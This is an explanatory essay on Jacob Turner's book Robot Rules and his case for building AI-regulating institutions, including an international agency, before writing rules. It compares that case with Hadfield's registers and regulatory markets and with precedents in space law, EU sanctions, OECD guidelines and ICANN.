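# Jacob Turner's Robot Rules and its case for an international AI regulator

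## The book and its argument for building institutions before writing rules

*Robot Rules* (2019), by the English barrister Jacob Turner, is a book about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Palgrave Macmillan published it in late 2018. Turner's main claim is that governments should design the institutions that will write the rules for AI before anyone writes the rules. He thinks one of those institutions should be an international agency.

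Turner told The Jewish Chronicle that he came to AI from international law and the law of war, and was particularly interested in autonomous weapons. He had worked as judicial assistant to Lord Mance, later deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, and in 2016 he helped Mance prepare a ten-minute speech for a conference on the future of law. They chose AI regulation as the subject. Turner found that very little had been written about it, kept working on it, and two years later had a book of several hundred pages.

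In *Why we need robot rules*, a short article introducing the book, Turner sorts the legal problems into three groups. The first, responsibility, covers who pays when AI causes harm and who owns what it creates. The second, rights, covers whether an AI system should have legal personality, which would let it hold property, sue and be sued, as a company can. The third, ethics, covers how AI should make hard choices and whether people should keep some choices for themselves. After the chapters on responsibility and rights, the book turns to regulation. Chapter 6, "Building a Regulator", covers institutions, and the next two chapters cover rules for the people who build AI and for the systems themselves.

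### What counts as AI

Turner spends much of the first chapter of Robot Rules defining AI, because people can only obey a rule if they can tell what it covers. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars, for example, defined AI too broadly, as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Turner points out that headlights that switch on automatically at dusk would meet that test, though they need only a light sensor and a simple circuit. Nevada repealed the wording two years later.

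For the purposes of regulation only, Turner defines AI as the ability of something non-natural to "make choices by an evaluative process", as quoted in *Robot Rules Review* (Dent-Spargo, 2019). In a January 2019 lecture at Queen's Law, the law school of Queen's University in Canada, he explained the definition by distinguishing automation from autonomy. An automated program follows steps that a person fixed in advance, so someone can trace every result back to a programmer's choice, however long the chain. An autonomous system has a goal and some internal model of what it is trying to do, and it works out for itself how to reach that goal. A random process does not count as autonomous because it has no goal. Turner's definition therefore excludes older "expert systems", which apply hand-written rules, but includes most systems that learn from data.

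In his notes, Turner counts a system that mixes hand-written logic with a neural network as AI so long as the network has a determinative effect on the choice. A driver-assistance feature that handles only steering or speed could also qualify, even though a human does everything else. The definition doesn't require consciousness. It also doesn't require human-level ability, which lets Turner make his legal argument about systems that already existed in 2018. The chatbots that reached the public from late 2022 fit the definition as written.

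Turner keeps returning to the example of AlphaGo, a Go program built by the British company DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Computers had beaten champions before (IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s), so Turner was more interested in AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. The move baffled the experts and even AlphaGo's own programmers, and observers thought it was an error. Turner told his audience that it turned out, hours later, to be the winning move. The story is good evidence that AI can be unpredictable but weaker evidence that it can be independent, because DeepMind's engineers set the goal and AlphaGo only pursued it.

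### Whether AI needs new law

Unpredictability matters to lawyers because private law ties liability to causation. If one person's carelessness starts a chain of events and someone else's free choice then causes the damage, a court may treat that choice as an "intervening act" and not hold the first person liable. Turner suggested in the Queen's Law lecture that a sufficiently sophisticated and independent AI system could itself be an intervening act. The programmer would then not be liable, and because the AI system is not a legal person, the victim might have nobody to sue.

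This rests on the legal idea of agency, the capacity to act and to answer for the act, which the law has so far reserved for humans and for bodies that act through humans. The Law Gazette's reviewer contrasted AI with a bicycle, which will not redesign itself to go faster. In the book's third chapter, *Responsibility for AI*, Turner examines negligence, product liability, insurance, criminal law and several other regimes, and finds some difficulty in applying each to AI. Product liability is perhaps the clearest case. It assumes that a product stops changing once it leaves the factory, so that an injured customer can trace the fault to the design, the manufacture or a missing warning, but some AI systems keep learning after they are sold.

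Criminal law has a different problem, which is establishing intent. Turner describes some artists in Switzerland who gave a program a weekly allowance of bitcoin and let it shop on the dark web. Its purchases included illegal drugs, which drew the attention of the local police. Buying the drugs was clearly a guilty act, but it was hard to find a guilty mind behind it.

The opposing view is that existing principles need only be adapted, case by case. Bryson (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI does not change the basis of law, which is persuading humans to behave in ways that keep other humans secure. She adds that AI may make responsibility easier to trace, which directly challenges the argument from causation. The challenge has some force, because engineers can record what data a system trained on, who approved its release and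 what it did at each moment, which is more than anyone can do for a human driver. A company that releases a system it cannot predict has also made a choice, and a court could hold it liable for that choice without deciding whether the machine intervened.

In the lecture, Turner agreed that the law could keep attributing what AI does to its designers, at least for a time. But he worried that courts might stretch the old concepts so far that they no longer guided human choices, and that designers facing open-ended liability might keep useful systems off the market. The dispute is therefore less about whether old law can produce answers than about whether those answers would be good, and neither side had much evidence of their quality in 2019. Dent-Spargo found Turner convincing but thought the incremental view deserved fuller discussion.

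Turner also accepts that the dedicated AI rules he calls for could come through amendments to existing laws, but he rejects leaving the courts to make them.

### Who should write the rules

Discussions of robot law tend to begin with Isaac Asimov's 1942 Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Asimov later added a fourth law about harm to humanity. Turner points out that Asimov designed the laws to fail because his stories depended on it. They don't specify what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders or when its owner tells it to steal.

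Turner wants to ask who should write the laws for robots before asking what those laws should be. He had already made this argument in the abstract of his 2018 Oxford talk, *Robot Rules*, where the first step is to design institutions that can create rules. *The New Laws*, from Brooklyn Law School, starts with the laws themselves. It finds Asimov's laws hard to apply to self-driving cars, which could prevent many thousands of deaths a year but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and it proposes four new laws for the people who build robots to follow instead.

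In the Queen's Law lecture, Turner argued for building institutions first on the grounds that a rule-maker needs public trust, the power to enforce its rules and enough technical understanding to write sensible ones. His example of a rule written without that understanding comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law of 2018, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Turner traced that wording almost word for word to a 1995 directive, and he thinks the drafters had if-then programs in mind. A neural network runs on numerical weights and has no chain of logic that could be disclosed. An expert body with the power to revise its rules could have changed the phrase as the technology changed.

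Turner's lecture also compares the main codes of AI ethics then in circulation and finds a good deal of agreement among them, with explainability or transparency in every one. This supports his argument more than he acknowledges, because it suggests that there were already enough principles. Nobody had the job of deciding what "explainable" required of a particular system, or the power to insist on it.

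Companies were among the first to try to set principles for AI. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others founded the Partnership on AI, which also included campaign groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Turner complains that its principles were so general that they settled very little, and that firms have a motive to publish principles because appearing to behave well may discourage governments from regulating them. The Partnership's board had six members from companies and six from non-profit organisations, but Turner leaves open whether it would ever really challenge the big technology firms. He wants companies to help draw up the rules, along with academics, lawyers and the public, but he wants public bodies to settle the principles.

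In chapter 6, Turner includes regulatory capture, in which a public regulator comes to serve the industry it should be controlling, among the reasons for designing institutions before laws. The danger is easy to see in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. A regulator that recruits from them and depends on them for facts may well come to share their view of the problems.

Turner also wants general principles that hold across industries, since similar problems arise in very different settings. A hospital program's decision about which patient to treat first involves the same sort of trade-off as a self-driving car's decision when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is an example of what he is trying to improve on, because it covers only one industry and leaves part of the liability question open. When an insured car crashes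 while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, the programmer or somebody else, but the Act does not settle which of them is liable.

His other reason is technical. Narrow AI does one task or a few, while general AI would handle an unlimited range, and Turner expects systems to move gradually along the spectrum between them. A regulator responsible for a single industry would then be overseeing systems used in dozens. Events have mostly supported him. The European Union modelled its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, on product safety law and sorted systems by their use. Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced major last-minute revisions, because people could use the same model for almost anything. Specialist regulators still have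 work to do, since somebody has to apply the general principles to scans and prescriptions, and a medical regulator knows what harm a wrong diagnosis can do.

The last step in Turner's argument is to prefer legislatures to judges. A court can answer only the question that two particular litigants bring to it, and only if they do not settle first. Turner argues that test cases are rarely the best way to make policy on ethical and social questions, and that the resulting law may be haphazard and contradictory. Two American cases from his lecture illustrate this. A Wisconsin court upheld a prison sentence that relied on a black-box program. A Texas court sided with Houston teachers whose jobs depended on black-box scores, but the case never went to trial. The cases involved different facts and rights, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they give a public authority little guidance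 on when it may use an opaque system. In his foreword to the book, Lord Neuberger, president of the UK Supreme Court until 2017, calls Turner's preference for legislation convincing, an endorsement that carries some weight because it comes from a judge.

### The example of genetically modified crops

Turner's argument also involves public trust, which he illustrates with the history of genetically modified (GM) food. In the account he gave at Queen's Law, interest groups took over the European debate in the 1970s and persuaded the public and politicians that GM food was unnatural and dangerous, although he said no scientific evidence showed any harm. Europe eventually licensed only one GM crop, a maize grown in Spain. In the United States, by his account, the Food and Drug Administration spent the same decade educating the public and involving it through citizens' juries and consultation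 panels, so people trusted the rules when they came. He said 78 percent of American corn was GM. Turner concludes that public consultation decides whether a new technology wins acceptance.

That explanation is less certain than the contrast itself, because a comparison of two places cannot isolate one cause. Europe and the United States also differ in their farming, food cultures and politics, and any of these might have produced the contrast. Turner himself cites a review by Melissa Finucane and Joan Holup of the psychological, social and cultural factors that affect how risky people think GM food is, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on consultation alone. The corn figure is also a poor measure of trust, because it measures how much farmers grow, and farmers may grow a crop that shoppers dislike or never notice.

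One can still make the weaker claim that lost trust can keep a technology off the market, whatever experts think of its safety. That is reason enough to worry about an AI regulator's legitimacy from the beginning, but it doesn't prove that citizens' juries would make the regulator legitimate.

### Hadfield's case for legal infrastructure

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, has since made a similar complaint about priorities. By mid-2025, US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI, and much of the debate was about what limits to impose. Hadfield thinks the debate neglects "legal infrastructure", by which she means the rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and put them into effect. Like Turner, she denies that AI is a normal technology that normal legal methods can handle.

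Under the first of her three proposals, developers would enter their most advanced models in a national register. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, how they had tested it and what they knew of its risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check a model's registration, so the government could halt its use quickly by suspending the entry.

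A second register would cover AI agents, programs that plan and act for someone with little supervision. A supplier with a claim against an agent's user could then find a person or company to sue, much as people now look up a company's registered address. This would directly address Turner's problem of the missing defendant, and legislators could still decide later who should be liable, or whether an agent should have legal personality.

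Her third proposal, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is a "regulatory market". The government would set required outcomes, such as self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. Licensed private firms would turn those outcomes into technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Every developer in the scheme would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete for business. A firm could lose its licence if its methods failed to deliver the outcomes.

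Hadfield's disagreement with Turner is narrower than it first appears. Both want public authorities to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Hadfield calls the current practice of leaving this to industry a democratic deficit. But she also sees a technical deficit. Private companies hold most of the knowledge of how advanced models behave, and there is no settled science for testing these models. A public regulator of the kind Turner wants might have full authority to write detailed rules and still not know what to write, so Hadfield would pay private firms to work that out.

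Firms that sell regulation will want to please their buyers, which creates a risk of capture. Hadfield replies that a firm loses its entire market share if the government finds that it has failed. She claims only that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may be less likely. She also concedes that the scheme depends on the government's capacity to regulate the licensed firms, so the same problem could arise in that oversight.

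Turner and Hadfield also differ on timing and geographic scope. Turner would design a regulator now, while Hadfield would start with a register and use what officials learn from it to decide whether new agencies are necessary. Her register is national, and foreign developers would have to register before selling into the country. That should work for a country whose market is too big for developers to give up. A small country lacks that leverage, so Turner's preference for common international rules offers it more.

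## The international regulator Turner proposes, its legal tools and its powers

Turner wants some of the rules for AI to come from an international agency that would work alongside national regulators. He gives three reasons in chapter 6 of *Robot Rules*: national boundaries are arbitrary for AI, uncertainty about the rules is costly, and companies can exploit gaps between countries' rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also proposed an international AI agency in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), on the grounds that global problems need global solutions.

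### Three reasons for acting internationally

The argument about boundaries starts from the fact that software crosses them easily. A company can write a system in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it everywhere, so the law that governs a particular decision may depend on where the data centre is. Simon Chesterman similarly notes in *New Institutions* (2021) that differing national approaches already hinder cybersecurity, and he expects the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI to make the problem worse.

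But a company always has staff, a bank account and customers within reach of some government. Turner's Queen's Law lecture gives the example of the EU's privacy law, which applies to a Canadian company that handles data from people in Europe, even if it only records a European visitor's click on its website. Fines go up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU needed no treaty with Canada to do this, but the law, like Hadfield's register, depends on a market that companies want to stay in. Chesterman also thinks that public control of AI depends on the active involvement of states. The agency he imagines would coordinate them and enforce a few global "red lines", which is about as much as the argument from boundaries can support.

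In the lecture, Turner used Brexit to illustrate the cost of having separate rules. Britain was trying to leave a system of common standards and was finding out how large the resulting trade barriers could be. Most countries had no AI rules in January 2019, and he saw a chance to agree on common ones before similar barriers went up. That chance has largely gone. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes how differences between EU, American and Chinese rules now raise compliance costs, leave companies unsure of their liability and push them to keep data inside national borders.

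Uncertainty and differences between national rules are separate problems, though. A company may know what three countries require and still have to pay for three versions of its product. A single global code as general as the Partnership on AI's principles would be uniform but still leave everyone uncertain. Differences also have some value while governments are still finding out what works. If every country had adopted the same code in 2019, there would have been no other approach to compare it with. Global Trade Alert thinks governments underestimate the urgency of aligning their AI rules, but it also calls the current variety an opportunity for rapid learning.

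Turner's remaining reason is regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to the country whose rules are weakest. United Nations University warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work somewhere with fewer restrictions, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. How well this works depends on what the rule covers. If a country regulates the training of a system, the developer can train it elsewhere. If the country regulates sales to its own citizens, the developer can't escape the rule by moving the laboratory unless it also gives up those customers. The case for international rules is strongest when someone builds a dangerous system abroad and uses it against a country, because that country's sales rules don't protect it.

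Governments also compete with each other, sometimes by adding rules. Turner told his audience that Britain hurried through its 2018 law on self-driving cars partly to beat Germany, because it thought a clear legal framework would attract manufacturers. He expects similar competition over whether an AI system can be a legal person. If a small jurisdiction that can legislate quickly, such as Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands, allowed it, he predicts a "domino effect" as other countries tried not to lose business. *AI regulation*, an article on the political economy of these laws, argues that governments and companies will have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. A country that tightens its own rules to stop companies exploiting gaps elsewhere increases the differences between countries' laws.

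### One developer and three sets of rules

Suppose a small company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Country A requires the company to keep each applicant's data for five years, so that a court can reconstruct the decision. Country B requires the company to delete the data after six months. Country C allows any retention period but requires the data to stay on servers in C, where a local inspector must test the program.

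The company can usually cope by running three versions of the program. If each costs £300,000 a year to maintain and test, it spends £900,000. A giant competitor spends about the same, but that is a far smaller share of its revenue, so the rules favour the giant. A worse problem arises when somebody living in A applies for a job in B and both countries claim jurisdiction. No version of the program is then lawful, so the company has to break one law or turn the applicant away. It also can't combine C's data with the rest to check whether the program treats any group unfairly.

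Suppose the three countries adopt a common code, with a two-year limit on keeping data and one shared test. The company runs one version for £300,000, and the applicant who crosses a border is no longer a problem. But A's courts lose three years of evidence, the company holds B's citizens' data four times as long, and C gives up its inspector. Each government presumably had a reason for its original rule. The code also needs somebody to interpret it, because if A's courts read the test more strictly than B's, the company will soon be maintaining separate versions again.

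### Why states might agree

Turner expects states to accept a global code out of self-interest and some altruism. In his lecture, the self-interest is mostly about trade, since common rules let companies sell across borders, which raises national income and benefits consumers. States can also gain prestige and influence. He compared China's ambitions in AI regulation with the position of the United States after the Bretton Woods agreements, which designed the postwar monetary system. The main institutions and academics were in America, and he thinks this contributed to American economic power for decades. A country that writes AI rules also wants others to follow them, so that its own companies aren't alone in following them.

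These motives could produce an agreement, but they could just as easily produce a fight over whose rules to adopt. Every government may prefer a common code to none and still prefer its own to any other. Once governments have agreed on a technical format, they have little reason to cheat, because a company that ignores the format only makes its products incompatible. They have more reason to cheat on a costly safety rule, because each country gains if the others obey it and its own companies don't. Self-interest may therefore lead a government to sign an agreement and then tempt it not to enforce the rule.

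Altruism would have to help here, and it is harder to rely on. In his foreword to Turner's book, Lord Neuberger mentions that some experts think human survival could depend on settling how people live alongside AI. If they are right, a government needs no altruism to care about the outcome, because its own citizens are at risk too, but it would still need a reason to trust its rivals. The book's two examples of states agreeing anyway are the Outer Space Treaty and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

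### The legal tools

Turner answers reluctant governments by arguing that states can coordinate through international law without handing everything to a single rule-making body. The tools he proposes range from binding treaties to training for lawyers.

A treaty is formally the most demanding legal tool because it binds every state that joins, though not those that stay out. In some countries, including Britain, the legislature must also pass a law before a treaty can change people's rights there. The Law Gazette review describes Turner's starting point as a treaty of broad propositions, with the details to follow. Governments find broad propositions easier to sign, but "AI must be safe" would commit them to very little until somebody negotiated the details. The hard disagreements would reappear during those negotiations.

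Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions move to the international level only where national bodies cannot make them equally well. It limits what a state has to give up. For instance, the agency might handle the safety test for a model used in a hundred countries, while each country kept its own rules on whether a self-driving taxi may use a bus lane. The EU wrote the principle into its treaties and gave national parliaments a way to enforce it. If parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a proposed law within eight weeks, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must reconsider it, though it may still go ahead. An AI agency would need some procedure of this kind, because otherwise it would decide the limits of its own powers.

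Turner also wants rules of varying force, and in the lecture he used the EU's instruments to explain them. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a state has to accept a law that its own parliament did not pass. A directive fixes the result and leaves each state to write the law that achieves it. States are asked only to consider a recommendation. (Turner grouped EU "decisions" with recommendations at the weaker end, but a decision binds whoever it is addressed to.) National versions of the EU's 1995 privacy directive diverged, and the EU replaced it with the 2018 regulation.

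That history suggests that AI rules could sensibly start loose and tighten as governments gain confidence. But tight rules depend on legal arrangements that hardly exist outside the EU. EU regulations work because national courts apply EU law even against their own governments, and because the EU has a court whose rulings bind its members. Few states would accept that kind of authority from a new AI agency, so it would probably have to use something closer to directives and recommendations.

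A model law is a text that experts draft internationally and that each state may choose to enact, with or without changes. Turner's example is the 1985 arbitration law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. Arbitration is a private alternative to court that companies from different countries often use to settle disputes. Turner pointed out that nobody told Ghana and Scotland to have the same arbitration law, and that similar laws make trade between countries easier. Scotland is a less clear example than he suggested, because it adopted the UNCITRAL law in 1990 but replaced it with its own arbitration act in 2010. It was free to do this because a state that adopts a model law has no obligation to keep it.

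This example is also difficult to apply to AI. Companies can usually choose where to hold an arbitration, and they prefer places whose law they recognise, so a country can win business by adopting the standard text. A strict AI safety law might drive business away. Model laws therefore seem better suited to questions such as who is liable when a system causes damage, where companies mostly want a predictable answer, than to restrictions they would rather avoid.

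The last tool is an International Academy for AI Law and Regulation, which would develop and share expertise in international AI law. States would need to contribute little more than some money and some students. The Law Gazette reviewer, who doubted that the Outer Space Treaty offered many lessons, thought the Academy "perhaps more realistic". The International Maritime Law Institute in Malta is a precedent, having trained government lawyers, many of them from developing countries, since the late 1980s. Private bodies have begun some of this work for AI. In June 2026 the International Bar Association launched an Artificial Intelligence Institute, which IBA (2026) describes as an initiative to promote responsible governance through international cooperation. However, the IBA is an association of lawyers, so it has no duty to train officials from countries that cannot afford their own experts.

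### Monitoring, inspection and sanctions

Turner's enforcement plan combines monitoring and inspections, sanctions for non-compliance, and coordination with national regulators. Coordination matters most from day to day because an international agency has no police and cannot search an office without the host country's permission. National regulators would have to investigate companies, and the agency would check that they did so properly.

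Inspection is harder for AI than for many other dangerous technologies. Chesterman models his imagined agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and polices nuclear energy. Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and compare the amount with the country's records. An AI inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. To judge how the model behaves, the inspector would need access to it, the developer's test results and probably the people who built it. Governments and companies would worry about secrets leaking to competitors.

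For sanctions, Turner uses two existing systems as case studies. One is aimed at states and the other at companies.

#### The EU and its member states

The first case study is about how the EU sanctions its own members. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which protects basic values such as democracy and the rule of law, best fits this description. At its warning stage, four-fifths of the member governments, with the European Parliament's consent, may find a "clear risk of a serious breach". To go further, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. Governments can then suspend some of the offender's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority, which requires a large share of both the states and the EU's population.

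The Commission started this procedure against Poland in December 2017 over the independence of its courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Governments held hearings on both countries but did not even vote on the warning. Poland and Hungary could each block a unanimous finding against the other. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after a new government came to power and promised reforms. By the start of 2026, no state had lost its vote under Article 7.

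The EU has had more success with financial penalties. Under a separate and much more routine procedure, set out in Articles 258 to 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission writes to a state it believes is breaking EU law, gives it time to comply and then takes it to the EU's Court of Justice. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can go back and ask for a fine. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million euros for each further day of delay, for disobeying an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary didn't pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds Hungary was due to receive.

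Even that did not quickly change Hungary's asylum policy, but the EU could at least collect the penalty. An AI agency would be weaker because it would have no farm subsidies or building grants to withhold. Its members could agree to keep a defaulting country's AI products out of their markets. That would hurt a small exporter badly, but a country with a huge home market much less. It would also hurt the members' own customers somewhat.

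#### The OECD Guidelines

Turner's other case study is the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on matters such as human rights, labour and the environment. They don't bind the companies, but each of the roughly fifty governments that support them must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints.

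A trade union, a campaign group or anyone else with a legitimate interest can complain that a company has not followed the Guidelines. The Contact Point first decides whether the issue is genuine and merits further examination. If so, it offers to mediate. It publishes the outcome if the two sides agree. If they don't, or if the company refuses to take part, it publishes a statement, usually with recommendations. Some Contact Points also say whether the company breached the Guidelines. No Contact Point can force a company to attend, hand over documents, pay compensation or stop what it is doing.

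Publicity can still have an effect. In 2008 the campaign group Survival International complained to the British Contact Point about the mining company Vedanta. The company planned a bauxite mine on hills in eastern India that the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred. Vedanta did not cooperate, and in 2009 the Contact Point found that Vedanta had failed to consult the community properly. The Church of England sold its Vedanta shares a few months later. The mine never opened, but the decisive refusals came from the Indian government and village councils, which had legal powers that the Contact Point lacked.

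Some governments attach a modest penalty to the process. Canada, for example, can withdraw its help with foreign trade from a company that won't take part in good faith. For AI, a system like this would let injured people complain about a foreign developer without first working out which court to use. It would do little to uncover problems known only inside the company, since a Contact Point depends largely on the information the two sides choose to give it.

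### What the proposal leaves open

The section of Robot Rules that proposes the agency and gives the three reasons for it is about two pages long. No heading in chapter 6 concerns membership, voting, budget or technical staff, and Turner's lecture doesn't settle these matters either. Some of these details would determine whether the agency could work at all. Dent-Spargo thought the book would have benefited from a few concrete recommendations, though he accepted that Turner was offering a blueprint for future institutions.

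Membership is the most awkward problem. Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examine the history of other international regimes and find that a central body has difficulty getting states to join while keeping its rules strict. They count political power and efficiency in favour of centralising, and think a well-designed body might stop states and companies from shopping around for the forum that suits them. But they warn that a central body could be slow and brittle. An agency without the United States or China would miss most of the leading developers, and to get both to join, it might have to accept rules that change very little.

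Voting raises the same conflict. If every member has a veto, one government can protect its own companies indefinitely, as the Article 7 cases suggest. If a majority can bind the rest, the countries with the most advanced AI may not join. Weighting votes by economic size might persuade them to join, but a few powerful countries would then write the rules for everyone else. United Nations University raises a similar worry about technical standards organisations, whose norms can reflect the priorities of only a few actors when representation is narrow.

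Governments could fund the agency, or developers could fund it through fees. A government can stop contributing if it is unhappy with the agency, while fees would make the agency depend on the industry it regulates. Either way, the agency would need a lot of money, because the engineers who can examine an advanced model can also earn very high salaries building one. The Academy might produce lawyers who understood AI, but the inspectors would also need computing power and access to the models.

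When Canada and France announced an international panel on AI at the end of 2018, Turner complained in his lecture that nobody knew whether it would repeat the work of existing bodies, replace them or bring them together. His own proposed agency would also have to fit in among those bodies.

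## The precedents of space, internet names, technical standards, aviation and shipping

Turner's agency would need the support of governments that already disagree about AI, so he looks for other technologies on which governments have agreed. Chapter 6 of *Robot Rules* has case studies of space law and ICANN, and chapter 7 has a section on industry standards bodies. No heading in the book concerns aviation or shipping, and Turner didn't mention either in his Queen's Law lecture. Other writers on AI governance often mention them because both industries, unlike space, have an international body that checks whether governments follow the rules.

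### The Outer Space Treaty

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could both put objects into orbit, and each had reason to fear that the other would station nuclear weapons there or claim the Moon. In 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space, which states then wrote into treaties, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. The Assembly adopted the first, the Outer Space Treaty, in December 1966. It opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October.

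The Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, is only a few pages long. Every state may explore space, but none may claim the Moon or any other part of it as territory. No party may put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Moon is for peaceful purposes only, which rules out military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres, although soldiers may take part in research there. A state is responsible for what its own agencies and its private companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise the companies. If a space object damages another country or its people, the state that launched it is liable.

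Turner finds the timing of the Outer Space Treaty encouraging. He told his audience at Queen's Law that the United States and the Soviet Union signed it when they were about as close as they could be to destroying each other, and that they began with "fairly high level propositions" that supported more detailed cooperation later. Later history partly supports him. Four more treaties followed, on rescuing astronauts, liability, registering space objects and the Moon. The 1972 liability convention turned one broad sentence into a working rule that a launching state pays for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The 1979 Moon Agreement was much less successful. It tried to settle how countries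 would share the Moon's resources, and the United States, Russia and China never joined, seemingly because a lot of money was at stake.

Turner also gives the treaty too much credit for the International Space Station, GPS and satellites that don't crash into each other. The space station's partners signed their own agreement in 1998. States coordinate satellite frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that began in the age of the telegraph. ITU members meet regularly to update a binding treaty of technical radio rules, which each state then applies to its own companies, according to an article in E-International Relations. The ITU is arguably a better precedent for Turner's agency than the space treaty.

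#### Cross's objection

Law Gazette reviewer Michael Cross doubted the space precedent. He argued that both powers had their own reasons for presenting space exploration as peaceful science and meanwhile carried out covert research "in blatant breach of the treaty's lofty principles".

The charge of breach is hard to sustain, and a charge of hypocrisy would be fairer. Cross gives no examples of a breach, and the treaty restricts less than people tend to assume. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes, but in orbit it bans only weapons of mass destruction. Spy satellites were therefore lawful, and so was the cannon that the Soviet Union fitted to a space station in the 1970s. The closest thing to a breach was a Soviet system for sending a nuclear warhead part of the way around the Earth, but the American defence secretary said in 1967 that testing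 it did not violate the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit.

Cross's point about motives is stronger, although Turner could reply that he expects states to act out of self-interest anyway. The precedent is weak because the two powers gave up so little. A warhead in orbit is expensive and harder to control than a missile in a silo, and neither country could occupy the Moon. A comparable AI treaty would restrict systems that the United States and China are spending enormous sums to build. Each side could also watch the other's rockets take off, whereas a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show what the computers inside are training.

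Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reports that Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher and Cambridge fellow, shares Turner's view of the treaty as a roadmap for AI. It adds that in 2018 the United States blocked a Canadian and French plan for an AI regulatory body, on the grounds that it would hold back American innovation. Since the United States rejected this plan from two allies after agreeing to the 1967 treaty with its main enemy, the strength of a rivalry may matter less to reaching agreement than what each side has to give up.

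#### A treaty without a regulator

The Outer Space Treaty created no agency, court or penalty. A state that expects another's activity to interfere with its own may ask for consultations. States may visit each other's bases on the Moon, with notice and on a reciprocal basis, but they have no right to inspect a satellite in orbit. Amendments bind only the states that accept them, and any party can leave on a year's notice. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. Other governments protested but took no further action.

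The Outer Space Treaty supports only part of Turner's case. It is decent evidence that rivals can agree on broad principles, but not that they would accept inspections. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit in almost sixty years, which a sceptic could even cite as evidence that an agency is unnecessary. But the treaty gives other countries no way to check, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing such a weapon.

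The duty to supervise private companies may be the part of space law most worth copying, because it makes a government answerable abroad for what its companies do. The duty has become harder to apply as space has become commercial. In Technology Policy Institute's *Fireside Chat with Frontiers of Space Policy Christopher Yoo* (2024), Yoo describes a deal that moved responsibility to a Dutch company, but the Dutch government then refused to accept that responsibility. *Space AI* (2025) calls the existing treaties a "skeleton" of responsibility, with little guidance on verification or fail-safes. An AI model can change owners more easily than a satellite and can be in thousands of places at once.

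### ICANN

A domain name has to lead to the same place wherever someone types it. That depends on a single master list, the root, which records who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .uk. If two countries kept different roots, the same address could open a different website in each.

In the internet's early decades, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed the root almost single-handedly under a US government contract. Commercial interest and arguments over who should take over both grew in the 1990s. In 1998 the job went to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation under American law, overseen by the US Department of Commerce. According to E-International Relations, the department could reject ICANN's decisions but very rarely did. In 2014 the department unexpectedly announced that it would hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community",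 and its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

ICANN is a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, engineers, campaign groups and ordinary users make policy alongside governments. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice if 60 percent of its members agree. The retailer Amazon benefited from this system when it applied to run .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region of South America. In 2013 the committee advised ICANN to refuse the application, and ICANN did, but Amazon won an independent review and got the domain in 2019.

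ICANN enforces its rules by contract. It has agreements with the organisations that run top-level domains and with the registrars that sell names, and the registrars pass some of the terms on to their customers. A trademark owner who thinks somebody has taken its name can go to a private panel, which can transfer the name, and the loser can still go to court. A registrar that breaks its agreement can lose its accreditation and therefore its business. This works because ICANN controls a bottleneck, since a top-level domain missing from the root is useless to almost everyone. AI has no equivalent of the root, so a developer can release a model without asking anybody to list it. Hadfield's national register is an attempt to create that kind of bottleneck by law.

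#### Is ICANN a public rule-maker?

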